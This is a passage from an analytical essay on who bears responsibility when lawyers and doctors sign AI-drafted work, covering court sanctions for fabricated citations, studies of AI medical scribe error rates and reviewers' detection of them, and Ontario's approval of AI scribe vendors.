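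The fake cases were only part of the reason for Ohio's suspension, which looks like the harshest outcome in the table. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal judge told the lawyer to produce four cases that nobody could find, and she submitted 1,395 pages of other cases. At a hearing she offered three substitutes, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026 she had paid none of the $7,500 penalty. She also owed a couple $625,000 for malpractice in an unrelated dispute about a roof. A lawyer with four invented cases and an otherwise clean record would probably not get the same result.

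English courts took a similar view of the signer's duty. In June 2025 the High Court decided two cases together: *Ayinde*, a homeless man's claim against a London council, and *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI. The judges held that either she had knowingly included fake citations or her denial was untrue, so the threshold for contempt of court was met. They chose not to begin contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior, and referred her to her regulator. In *Al-Haroun*, the solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges referred him to his regulator too, because a lawyer still has to check research that comes from a client.

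### What moves the penalty

As far as the American orders in the table show, no one looked up the citations before filing. The orders therefore establish that filing without checking citations is a breach, but not how thorough a check must be. Manasco wrote that typing errors and reasonable disagreements about what a case means are different from bogus citations. A lawyer who opened every case but missed an altered quotation would have a much better defence than any lawyer in the table, but the orders do not settle whether it would succeed.

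Honesty after an error clearly affects how courts treat lawyers. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, contrasts two cases from the same federal district in Oregon, *Couvrette* and *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*. In *Peacock*, a law firm that had included two invented citations promptly admitted it and took steps that satisfied the court. In *Lnu*, the judges fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before the court for six months, attributing the severity to their repeated lack of candour. The signer in *Fletcher* also paid more because she had not been forthcoming. In August 2026 a Florida appeals court fined an unapologetic lawyer and referred him to the state bar over at least 46 hallucinations, as Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports.

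But candour only reduces the penalty. The lawyers in *Johnson* were candid and contrite but were still removed from the case, as was the lawyer in *Farris*.

Repeated errors bring heavier penalties. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reproduces an order from a suit involving the media company Frankspeech, whose two lawyers had already paid $3,000 each for defective citations. When new citation errors appeared, the judge wrote that the earlier penalty had done little good and ordered the lawyers to explain why she should not impose $5,000. Errors across several filings in one case also count as repetition. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs after finding fictitious or inaccurate citations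 in three filings.

The lawyer's role usually matters too, but judges disagree about how much.

### Lawyers who signed but did not draft

In *Lexos*, a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held that five lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing a brief, although only one of them had used AI. Judge Julie Robinson fined four of them between $1,000 and $5,000, according to Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026). The lawyer who had used AI paid the most. Two co-signers at another firm paid $3,000 each and local counsel paid $1,000, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. Robinson did not fine the fifth lawyer.

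The court in *Wadsworth* took the same approach, fining the drafter $3,000 and the two lawyers who had let their signatures go on motions they had not read $1,000 each. When one of the two signers later asked to appear in a Massachusetts lawsuit, *Wilder v. President & Fellows of Harvard College*, the judge refused, citing his failure to review the Wyoming motions. The plaintiffs' new local counsel then asked the court to vacate that refusal.

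Manasco gave the same sanction to the partner who had used ChatGPT, the lawyer who had filed the motions and the supervisor who had barely read them. Neither the filer nor the supervisor knew about the AI, but each had assumed that somebody else was responsible for checking. The filer said he did not normally check citations added by his superiors, a habit that makes a senior lawyer's errors the least likely to be caught.

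She did release two lawyers whose names were typed at the bottom of the motions. One had only received copies of the drafts, and a colleague had added the other's name by mistake. A printed name therefore does not make a lawyer liable if the lawyer neither reviewed the document nor agreed to its use.

Courts require local counsel so that someone with a local licence answers for a visiting lawyer, but the visitor often does all the work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) describes Clarke's ruling on the local lawyer in *Couvrette*. The lawyer had not signed the briefs, and told reporters that he had not written, reviewed or researched them. Clarke ruled that this lack of involvement violated the district's rules, which require local counsel to participate meaningfully. He added that local counsel do not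 ordinarily have to verify a visiting lawyer's citations.

That is a sensible limit for someone who has not signed. Rule 11 applies to local counsel who do sign, as in *Lexos*, like anyone else. The argument for fining them less is that they contributed less to the error. Letting them off entirely would be odd, because the court would then have several signatures on a brief that no one had checked.

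### Opposing lawyers who did not notice

Judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to catch their opponents' fabricated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for fabricated citations and quotations. It found the appeal frivolous but refused to make him pay the opposing side's fees, because that side's lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them. Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's nonexistent cases, but did not sanction him because he had cited none himself. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* covers both decisions and adds that a federal court in Mississippi and an appeals court in Chicago have also faulted lawyers for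 missing such errors.

In a California dispute over custody of a dog, the woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The man's lawyer did not notice and put the same cases into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The man appealed because the order relied on fake cases, but the appeals court held that he had given up that argument because his own lawyer had drafted the order. This is closer to an ordinary failure by a signer than to *Nuvola*, since the man's lawyer had submitted the fake cases herself.

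Experts disagree about the trend toward sanctioning lawyers who miss invented cases in their opponents' filings. April Dawson, a law professor in North Carolina, told the ABA Journal that lawyers who read the cases their opponents rely on will discover any that do not exist. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, sees a slippery slope in sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Wilkinson has the better reading of Rule 11, which covers only what a lawyer presents to the court. But Dawson is right about competence, because a lawyer who answers an invented case as if it were real serves the client badly.

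Refusing fees to opposing lawyers who miss fake citations, as in *Noland*, avoids the problem with Rule 11 but penalizes the wrong person. The opposing lawyer's client normally owes those fees, so that client pays for the lawyer's inattention while the lawyer who filed the fakes saves money. Refusing fees does give opponents a reason to check citations. In October 2026 a New York federal judge rewarded such checking by ordering a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

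### Are the penalties consistent?

Courts agree that the signer is responsible, but the amounts they order lawyers to pay vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, and the median was $3,000. These figures mix fines with repayment of the other side's fees, which depends on how much the opponent spent.

Oregon has tried to set standard sanctions. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* covers invented cases, false quotations, citations that do not support the stated point, and made-up facts. In December 2025, in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, the same court set the $500 and $1,000 rates that Clarke borrowed for *Couvrette*. Within four months, it departed from them in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, imposing $10,000 (Konnath, 2026, *Ore. Atty Sanctioned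 $10K For Brief With Fabricated Citations*) when the rates came to at least $16,500. The judges gave the lawyer credit for his detailed explanation and new office procedures, and noted that he had responded before *Ringo* came out.

The number of errors explains little about the penalties in other cases. At those rates, *Mata*'s six invented opinions would cost $3,000, but the penalty was $5,000. The 16 false quotations in *Fletcher* would cost $16,000, but the signer paid $2,500, even though the judges did not believe the signer's answers. The five citations in *Johnson* would cost $2,500, but the lawyers paid no fine. Instead, they were removed from the case and had to tell all their other clients about the sanctions. Clarke also saw that, with fixed penalties, lawyers might decide the time saved on research is worth the risk, so he added the defendants' fees.

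Charlotin's list shows a sharper contrast between two federal rulings on 21 May 2026. A judge in California imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had used ChatGPT and cited three invented cases. A judge in northern Alabama, where *Johnson* was decided, removed a lawyer from a case over four false quotations from ChatGPT, barred the lawyer from the court for six months and referred the lawyer to the bar. The two lawyers may have behaved very differently afterwards, but the list's summaries do not record this. Still, false quotations from real cases are not obviously worse than invented cases, and the Alabama district's own precedent probably explains part of the difference in punishment.

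Some of this variation is reasonable, because deterring a lawyer, compensating an opponent and reviewing a whole career in a disciplinary court are different jobs. The differences over who pays are harder to justify. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay $31,100 but sanctioned none of their lawyers individually. Two months later, Judge Manasco sanctioned three lawyers but released their firm, which had warned its staff about ChatGPT and required written permission to use it for research.

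## What a careful signer can catch: evidence from medicine

When a legal filing cites an invented case, a judge can fairly conclude that nobody checked the citation. An error in an AI scribe's note is weaker evidence that the doctor didn't check it, because the doctor usually has only memory to check it against. How far people can rely on a doctor's signature therefore depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how many of the errors an attentive reader notices.

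Researchers have often counted the errors in drafts but have seldom tested which ones signers catch. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on trainee doctors' use of AI scribes, points out that relying on the signer assumes the signer is competent to find the errors and actually reviews the draft. It argues that the published evidence establishes neither.

### Three scribes, 142 consultations

In the summer of 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes (*One note in three*, 2026). British doctors had recorded 57 of them with actors playing the patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One product produced two styles of note, bringing the total to 565. The scribes received only the conversation, with no patient record.

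An AI model checked each note against its transcript twelve times. In eleven readings it looked for one known kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 that it rated important enough. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. The remaining 618 findings covered roughly 265 distinct errors, because several readings often found the same one. These errors were in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent. A physician on the team checked 21 of the findings and upheld 20. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study checked a separate 12 and upheld them all.

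The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for cramps.

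Two of the three scribes also wrote up telephone calls as though they had included a physical examination. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. The scribe had presented the patient's own account as a doctor's observation, which a later reader would give much more weight. Fox and colleagues found this error in ten consultations, but they give no rate because they do not know how many of the others took place by phone.

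Some of the 31.3 percent comes from the study's design. Without a patient record, the scribes filled in made-up names, sexes and dates instead of leaving them blank. One note named a patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8 percent. The rate also ranged from 13.5 to 43.4 percent across the four sources of consultations, so a different mix would have changed the overall rate. The team sells tools for evaluating AI systems, which gives it an interest in the subject, but it used none of them here and has published its prompts and findings so that others can rerun the study.

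### The same notes at 28 and 97 percent

The most useful part of the census for judging a signer is an experiment on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes under two instructions. Under the strict instruction, the model was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. Under the lenient one, it was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor.

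Under the strict instruction, the model confirmed 9.3 percent of the possible errors, and 27.8 percent of the notes had at least one confirmed error. Under the lenient instruction, it confirmed 79 percent, and 96.5 percent of the notes had at least one. The notes, transcripts and model were the same both times. A model from another company, given an equally strict instruction, found at least one error in 54.8 percent of the notes.

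There is no outside answer key to show which of these rates is right. The lenient question seems closer to what a doctor asks before signing, and when the two clinicians reviewed 13 important errors that the strict panel had thrown out, they judged all 13 genuine. But across everything they reviewed, both the errors the panel had accepted and those it had rejected, they turned down only one item in 46. This may be because people asked to confirm a flagged error tend to agree.

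The strict figure is better for assigning responsibility. It counts errors that are hard to dispute, and a signer cannot sensibly promise that a fussy colleague would find nothing to change. An error rate quoted in a dispute, by a patient's lawyer or by a vendor, means little until someone explains how the reviewers decided what to count.

The same problem affects the older research. Omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of scribe errors in earlier audits, compared with 23.1 percent in the census. This difference does not show that the newer scribes omit less, because the strict panel rejected most of the suspected omissions. It usually did so because the missing fact seemed unimportant or did not belong in that kind of note. In a quarter of a small sample, the reason was that the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

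### Doctors' own ratings, and notes without AI

Physicians who rated their own drafts reported fewer problems. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 356 drafts by 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to use a scribe in July and August 2024. The physicians found omissions in 18 percent of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. In 9.3 percent, the scribe had included something from the conversation that did not belong or attributed something to the wrong person. The physicians had no concerns about 68 percent of the drafts.

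In 19 drafts (5.3 percent), a physician found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

The omission rate is close to the census's 15.4 percent of notes, but the pilot measured something different. Its physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could report only the errors they noticed. The 18 percent is therefore closer to the rate of omissions caught than the rate of omissions made. The scribe is also now two years old.

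A high error rate would matter less to the signer's responsibility if doctors' own notes had errors just as often. In a 2026 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standardised primary care cases. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the AI notes scored lower in all ten areas of quality that the graders assessed, with the widest gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The scores are a fair test of which notes read better, but they do not measure how many errors the notes contain.

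Studies of specific errors are more favorable to AI scribes. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, cites a direct comparison in which AI left out less than clinicians did but hallucinated more and added more unnecessary detail. It also cites nursing research in which half of the patient problems mentioned aloud never reached the record. So a signature on a clinical note has never meant that the note was complete. The newer risk is invented sentences, which a doctor typing from scratch is unlikely to produce by accident, though templates and copied text can introduce them.

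### What doctors change before signing

Doctors in the Davis pilot changed a median of 9 percent of the words in a draft, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. They left 14.9 percent of drafts unedited. Many of the drafts that doctors barely changed may have been good, since the physicians found nothing wrong with two-thirds of the drafts they rated, so the low numbers are not clear evidence of careless signing. Draft quality alone is unlikely to explain a 36-fold difference between physicians, and some of it must reflect how closely they read or how much they care about style.

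When doctors do edit, they mostly change the substance, which is the right thing to check. Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final notes and sorted the edits into 713 groups. Of these, 40 percent involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3 percent symptoms, 27.3 percent medicines and 25.9 percent diagnoses. Only 7.2 percent were swaps between everyday and medical wording. One clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 milligrams. The sample contained only notes that a clinician had edited, so it cannot show how many notes were signed unread.

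### Experiments with known errors

To find out what signers miss, researchers need drafts with known errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing an AI draft. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in.

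Five out of six is encouraging, but the test was very easy. The physicians had written up the same cases by hand a little over an hour earlier, and the error concerned a procedure, which an emergency physician has good reason to check. The result also depends on that one error. Editing did not improve every aspect of the drafts. Independent physicians who did not know which version they were reading scored the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness, at 4.45 out of 5 compared with 4.38 for the edited ones.

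In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to reply to 18 patient messages, starting from AI drafts, four of which contained mistakes. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed the mistakes in all four. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

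The participants were practising doctors with only 18 replies to send, and they knew they were in a study, which usually makes people more careful. Their signatures would have looked the same whether or not they had caught the mistakes. If two-thirds of qualified people miss an error, it is hard to say that the one who signed it fell below the standard of the profession, and easier to say that the standard is lower than patients assume.

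Some reviews work very well. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those errors are probably easier to spot than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in context, while a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence around them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) describes it in nine Indian eye surgeons who answered patients' questions about cataract operations. When the surgeons could edit AI drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One later recalled a draft that told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. He would have said two weeks, but he let it stand because it was "not completely wrong". He had read the sentence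 and disagreed with it, but he held it to a lower standard than he would have held his own answer, and a signature doesn't show that either.

Nearly all of the time saved in the study came from drafts that the surgeons left unedited. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average, and handling a draft took 27.9. Edited drafts took 50.2 seconds each, while unedited ones work out at roughly 21. In Seoul, the median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing AI replies may take longer than writing them, based on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors.

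The more checking a doctor promises by signing a note, the less time an AI scribe saves. A hospital that buys a scribe to save time and then argues, after an error, that the doctor should have checked every line is relying on both the time savings and the full check.

### Missing sentences

Omissions ought to be harder to catch than inventions. A doctor can catch an invention by reading a sentence and asking whether what it describes happened, but to catch an omission, the doctor has to recall the visit independently and notice what the draft left out. Reading the draft may make this harder, because a fluent account tends to replace the reader's own memory of the visit. Software that links each sentence of the draft to the matching passage of the transcript helps with inventions but not with omissions, because an omission leaves no sentence to link.

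Software that checks notes has the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested AI models as reviewers in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Each model scored a correct note and a copy with one error, and was right if it gave the copy the lower score. Guessing would be right half the time. The eight versions of the reviewer were right 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, and 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was a missing fact.

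The researchers got better results when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. That is useful, but it misses most omissions. A doctor could adapt the method by jotting down the main points of a visit before opening the draft.

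According to the companion paper, the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. But they could compare the reply with the patient's message on the screen. A doctor signing a note after a consultation has no such text, so omissions may be harder to catch there than the experiment suggests. Nobody seems to have tested this with real notes.

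Omissions are also harder to blame on anyone, because a good note leaves things out. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their AI drafts and checked the notes physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item. If these omissions make the AI drafts defective, most of the physicians' own notes were defective too. An omission should count against the signer when a competent colleague would have included the missing fact and it mattered to what happened next, as an allergy or a warning sign usually does.

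### Twenty notes a day

If a doctor signs 20 notes a day from an AI scribe that makes errors at the census rate, about 6.3 of the drafts will contain an error. If the doctor catches a third of those, as in Biro's experiment, and corrects them completely, the doctor will still sign about 4.2 faulty notes a day, or 21 in a five-day week.

| Errors counted | Faulty drafts per 20 | Signed per day if the doctor catches one in three | Signed per day if the doctor catches five in six |
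|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed errors (31.3%) | 6.3 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Without invented identities and dates (24.8%) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Only errors a physician rated as seriously risky (5.3%) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The catch rates in this example are assumptions. One comes from replies to patients and the other from a single invented procedure, and nobody has measured the rate for scribe notes in an ordinary clinic. Fox and colleagues say they did not measure what a signing clinician would have caught. The example also overstates how many notes the doctor would fully correct, because the faulty notes in the census had about 1.5 distinct errors each, and a doctor who fixes one of two errors still signs a faulty note.

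Even so, the table makes it hard to treat a signed error as proof of carelessness. On the most favourable assumptions, a doctor who catches five errors in six still signs a faulty note every working day, and a note with a serious error about once a week. Most of these notes will harm nobody, but over a career nearly every doctor who uses a scribe, including the conscientious ones, will sign something untrue.

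More time for review would help, up to a point. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, or 90 minutes a day for 20 notes. Few clinics can spare that much time. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer quoted by Healthcare Dive, expects doctors to put less effort into review as they come to rely on AI scribes.

### After the signature

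An error in a signed note can spread to other records. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, describes how colleagues copy paragraphs from signed notes into later ones, referral letters summarise them, and billing codes and later AI tools draw on them. If an AI scribe leaves a patient's breathlessness out of the note, the next clinician may not know that it came up. If the dose is wrong, the next medication list may repeat it.

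Suppose a tired doctor signs the note with the invented aspirin allergy. Someone adds the allergy to the patient's list, and it is copied from there into a referral letter. Two years later an emergency doctor sees it in all three places and has no reason to doubt it. The first doctor, even if asked, is unlikely to remember an answer that was inaudible at the time.

Copying from earlier notes was already common before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54 to 78 percent duplication between successive notes in hospital records. Scribes add a new source of errors, and some may also repeat old ones. According to O'Kane and colleagues, the language model that drafts a note may use the patient's existing record as context. An error in last year's note could then turn up in this year's draft, and a doctor who checked the draft against the record would find that they matched.

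Sorin and Klang give examples but no measurements, and they call for studies that follow errors from the visit through every later use. Without such studies, it is unclear how many signed errors spread. When an error does spread, that affects who should answer for the harm. The first signer had a chance to stop the error while the visit was fresh. Each later signer had less to go on, and it was reasonable for most of them to believe the record. They should bear little of the blame unless something in front of them contradicted it, such as a patient who says she takes aspirin every day.

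### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offers an explanation for why the blame in such cases tends to fall on one person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but she argues that people who work with automated systems can end up protecting the technology and the company behind it, by absorbing the blame when the system fails. They are the nearest people to the failure, and everyone can see what they did, even if they controlled very little of what went wrong.

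One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion centred on their mistakes, although the automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying and then disconnected when they needed that skill.

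The argument fits AI scribes well in some respects. The doctor did not design the software and cannot see how it reached a sentence. A lawyer quoted by Healthcare Dive notes that an AI scribe resolves unclear statements silently, whereas a human scribe would ask. The doctor is then supposed to catch the scribe's errors from memory, at a rate that the experiments suggest most doctors cannot reach. Fox and colleagues explain that a scribe which summarises consultations does not count as a medical device in Great Britain, because a clinician is expected to review its summaries. The tool maker therefore does not have to follow the rules for medical devices.

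Unlike the pilots of flight 447, who had to keep flying, a doctor who cannot check a note can refuse to sign it without putting anyone's life at risk. The doctor can delete a doubtful sentence, write the note by hand, or stop using the scribe. A licence gives a doctor the authority to refuse, and patients and colleagues trust the signature because of that authority. On this view, a doctor who signs a note knowing that it is impossible to check has already done something wrong, even if the note contains no errors. Blaming that doctor is fair, because the doctor chose to sign.

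This reply is convincing for some errors. The clinician on the telephone knew that there had been no examination and could have deleted the section in a few seconds, without a recording, technical knowledge or unusual attention. The same applies to a drug the doctor never prescribed or a test that nobody has booked yet.

Refusing to sign works less well for errors the doctor does not notice. Most of the doctors in Biro's experiment thought the drafts were trustworthy while missing two-thirds of the faulty ones, so they would have had no reason to refuse. Expecting doctors who know about automation bias to refuse every AI draft would amount to banning the tool, and doctors miss things in their own notes as well. Refusing is also harder for some doctors than for others. A senior consultant can switch the scribe off, but a trainee may not feel able to in a clinic that books patients on the assumption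 that everyone uses it. In Seoul, the least experienced physician let the invented splint through.

The fairest reading of a doctor's signature is that the doctor has read the note and vouches for what they know at first hand: what they examined, what they prescribed, what they told the patient and what is still to be done. Fox and colleagues recommend that signers check a similar list most carefully, along with allergies and, where the record does not supply them, the patient's name and sex. A doctor who signs a false statement on one of those points should have a good explanation. But most colleagues would usually also fail to notice that the twentieth note of the day left out a detail from the middle of a long conversation, and more of the responsibility for that kind of error belongs with whoever chose the software and set the pace of the clinic.

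## Judging the organisation that supplied the tool

A hospital can be at fault for a false note even when the doctor who signed it was careless, because the hospital can make its own mistakes months earlier, when it chooses the AI scribe, decides how much to test it, and works out how many patients each doctor can see once the software is saving time. The evidence about those decisions is in contracts, test results and clinic schedules, so an investigator who reads only the note and its drafts will not find it.

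| What the organisation decides | Sign that it neglected the decision |
|---|---|
| Which tool to use | Nobody can say why it chose this product, or staff use their own chatbots because they have nothing suitable |
| How to test it | The only accuracy figures came from the vendor |
| How to train people | The training was generic or optional, and few people took it |
| How much time to allow for review | The schedule assumes the time savings and leaves no time for reading drafts |
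| How to supervise use | Logs show people signing long documents within seconds, and nobody asked why |
| How long to keep drafts | The vendor's default deletion period applied, or a draft disappeared after a complaint |
| What to do about known errors | Somebody had already reported the same error, and other users never heard about it |

None of these signs proves that the organisation caused a particular error. If a hospital bought an AI scribe without testing it, but the doctor deleted a correct dose and typed a wrong one, testing would have made no difference. The organisation should answer for an error if doing its own job properly would probably have prevented it or caught it sooner.

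### How Ontario approved 20 AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) is the most detailed public account of how an organisation chose AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of 20 approved vendors, which took effect in April 2025. Clinics could still buy other products, but a doctor who bought from the list relied on checks she could not easily repeat.

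To be approved, vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as security controls. Evaluators then scored each bid out of 530 points. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points, or 30 percent, and the accuracy of its notes up to 20, or 4 percent. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum in any category. A vendor with no points for accuracy, system security or bias controls could still have scored 437 and passed. A further 47 points covered the format of the notes and related features, including how the vendor monitored accuracy, but only the 20 accuracy points depended on notes the scribe had produced.

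Supply Ontario tested accuracy by sending every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their systems offline and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then compared the notes with the recordings.

All 20 approved products made at least one error. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests, or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six missed them in both.

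Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any of these products makes mistakes, or to rank them. If most of the twelve got the same drug name wrong, an unclear recording may be part of the reason, and the auditor general's account does not name the drug. But as the auditor general pointed out, without a live demonstration the vendors could have improved their results by processing a recording several times or altering the notes before submitting them.

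Supply Ontario's more serious fault was giving these errors so little weight in its scoring that they could not keep a vendor off the list. The auditors found the errors in the evaluators' own comments, so the evaluation had revealed the problem before approval. Supply Ontario therefore cannot claim, as a purchaser that never tested the product could, that it did not know about them.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, doctors who use scribes themselves thought the press had paid too much attention to hallucinations. They thought the bigger finding was how far the agency had relied on vendors' unverified claims about themselves. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security report or certification, and five had not submitted the required assessments of security threats and privacy risks.

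The auditor general also found that OntarioMD had advised doctors to review their notes, but that nobody required them to confirm in the software that they had done so. She recommended that vendors build in a control requiring doctors to attest, by signature or click, that they have reviewed the notes. Supply Ontario agreed but promised only to look into whether this was feasible for future purchases. It also agreed to set minimum scores and to consider live demonstrations, but refused to give accuracy and security more weight.

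### The doctors' reply

Physicians objected that the tests left out the human review that every scribe's notes are supposed to get. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, said that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes, and that the findings concerned a 2024 purchase rather than current use. Doctors interviewed in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026) made similar points. The president of the Canadian Medical Association compared checking a scribe's note with checking a medical student's. A geriatrician said he immediately corrected a draft that recorded a patient as abstaining from alcohol when the patient had two drinks a week.

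The reply is right that the tests measured drafts, so they cannot show how many errors reached patients' records. But this is a weaker defence of Supply Ontario, because if the system depends on doctors' review, the purchaser should want products whose errors doctors can catch and some evidence that the review takes place. Ontario had neither. In the review experiments described earlier, qualified people missed many of the errors planted in drafts.

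Newer scribes are probably better, as Falk and others argued, but Fox and colleagues still found important errors in nearly a third of the notes they tested in the summer of 2026. Participants in a round table held by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, concluded that because the tools change quickly, public bodies need to re-evaluate them regularly. An update can make a product better at some tasks and worse at others, so a hospital that last tested its scribe two versions ago knows little about the one its doctors use today.

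### Guidance that stops at the clinic door

According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England's April 2025 guidance directs hospitals and health professionals in England to use only scribes that the maker has registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. This is stricter than what Ontario required of organisations, but registration in that class relies largely on the manufacturer's own declaration, so it has some of the weakness of Ontario's first stage. Fox and colleagues (2026) say scribes that summarise consultations fall outside Great Britain's medical device rules, so a hospital should check what a registration now covers before relying on it.

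In England, the supplier must also produce evidence of clinical safety under one standard, and the organisation that deploys the product must produce its own under another (Atiku, 2026, *Regulating the drafting fiction*). This helps investigators, because a hospital that followed the guidance should have a file describing which errors it expected and how it planned to deal with them. A missing or copied file is a clear sign of neglect.

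Atiku analysed 74 official documents from several countries, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes. The documents share an assumption he calls a "drafting fiction", that the AI's text is provisional until a clinician reviews it. They therefore rely on the review to catch errors, but do not define the support a clinician needs to detect invented or missing information during an ordinary appointment. Atiku recommends that future guidance define reasonable verification, set aside protected time for it, and require organisations to monitor how the software performs across accents and languages.

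Until someone defines what the review must involve, organisations can satisfy the guidance by telling clinicians to review carefully. The hospital can do this without spending anything, but the doctor may not have time to follow the instruction.

Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* often found their introduction to the software generic. They asked for training specific to their role and specialty, and one said that limited guidance leaves people to learn by trial and error. In the Ontario civil service, only 1,800 of 55,000 employees, or about 3 percent, had taken the government's course on responsible AI use by August 2025. The auditor general thought the course was comprehensive, but it was optional.

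Ontario's auditors found a problem among civil servants that could arise in any organisation. The government had approved one AI chatbot for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but between April and August 2025 it accounted for about 6 percent of their use of generative AI websites. Ontario's monitoring showed that the other 94 percent went to popular sites the government had not approved. An organisation that knows its staff prefer other tools cannot easily blame an employee for using one if it has neither blocked those tools nor found out why staff avoid the approved one.

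### What law firms' managers must do

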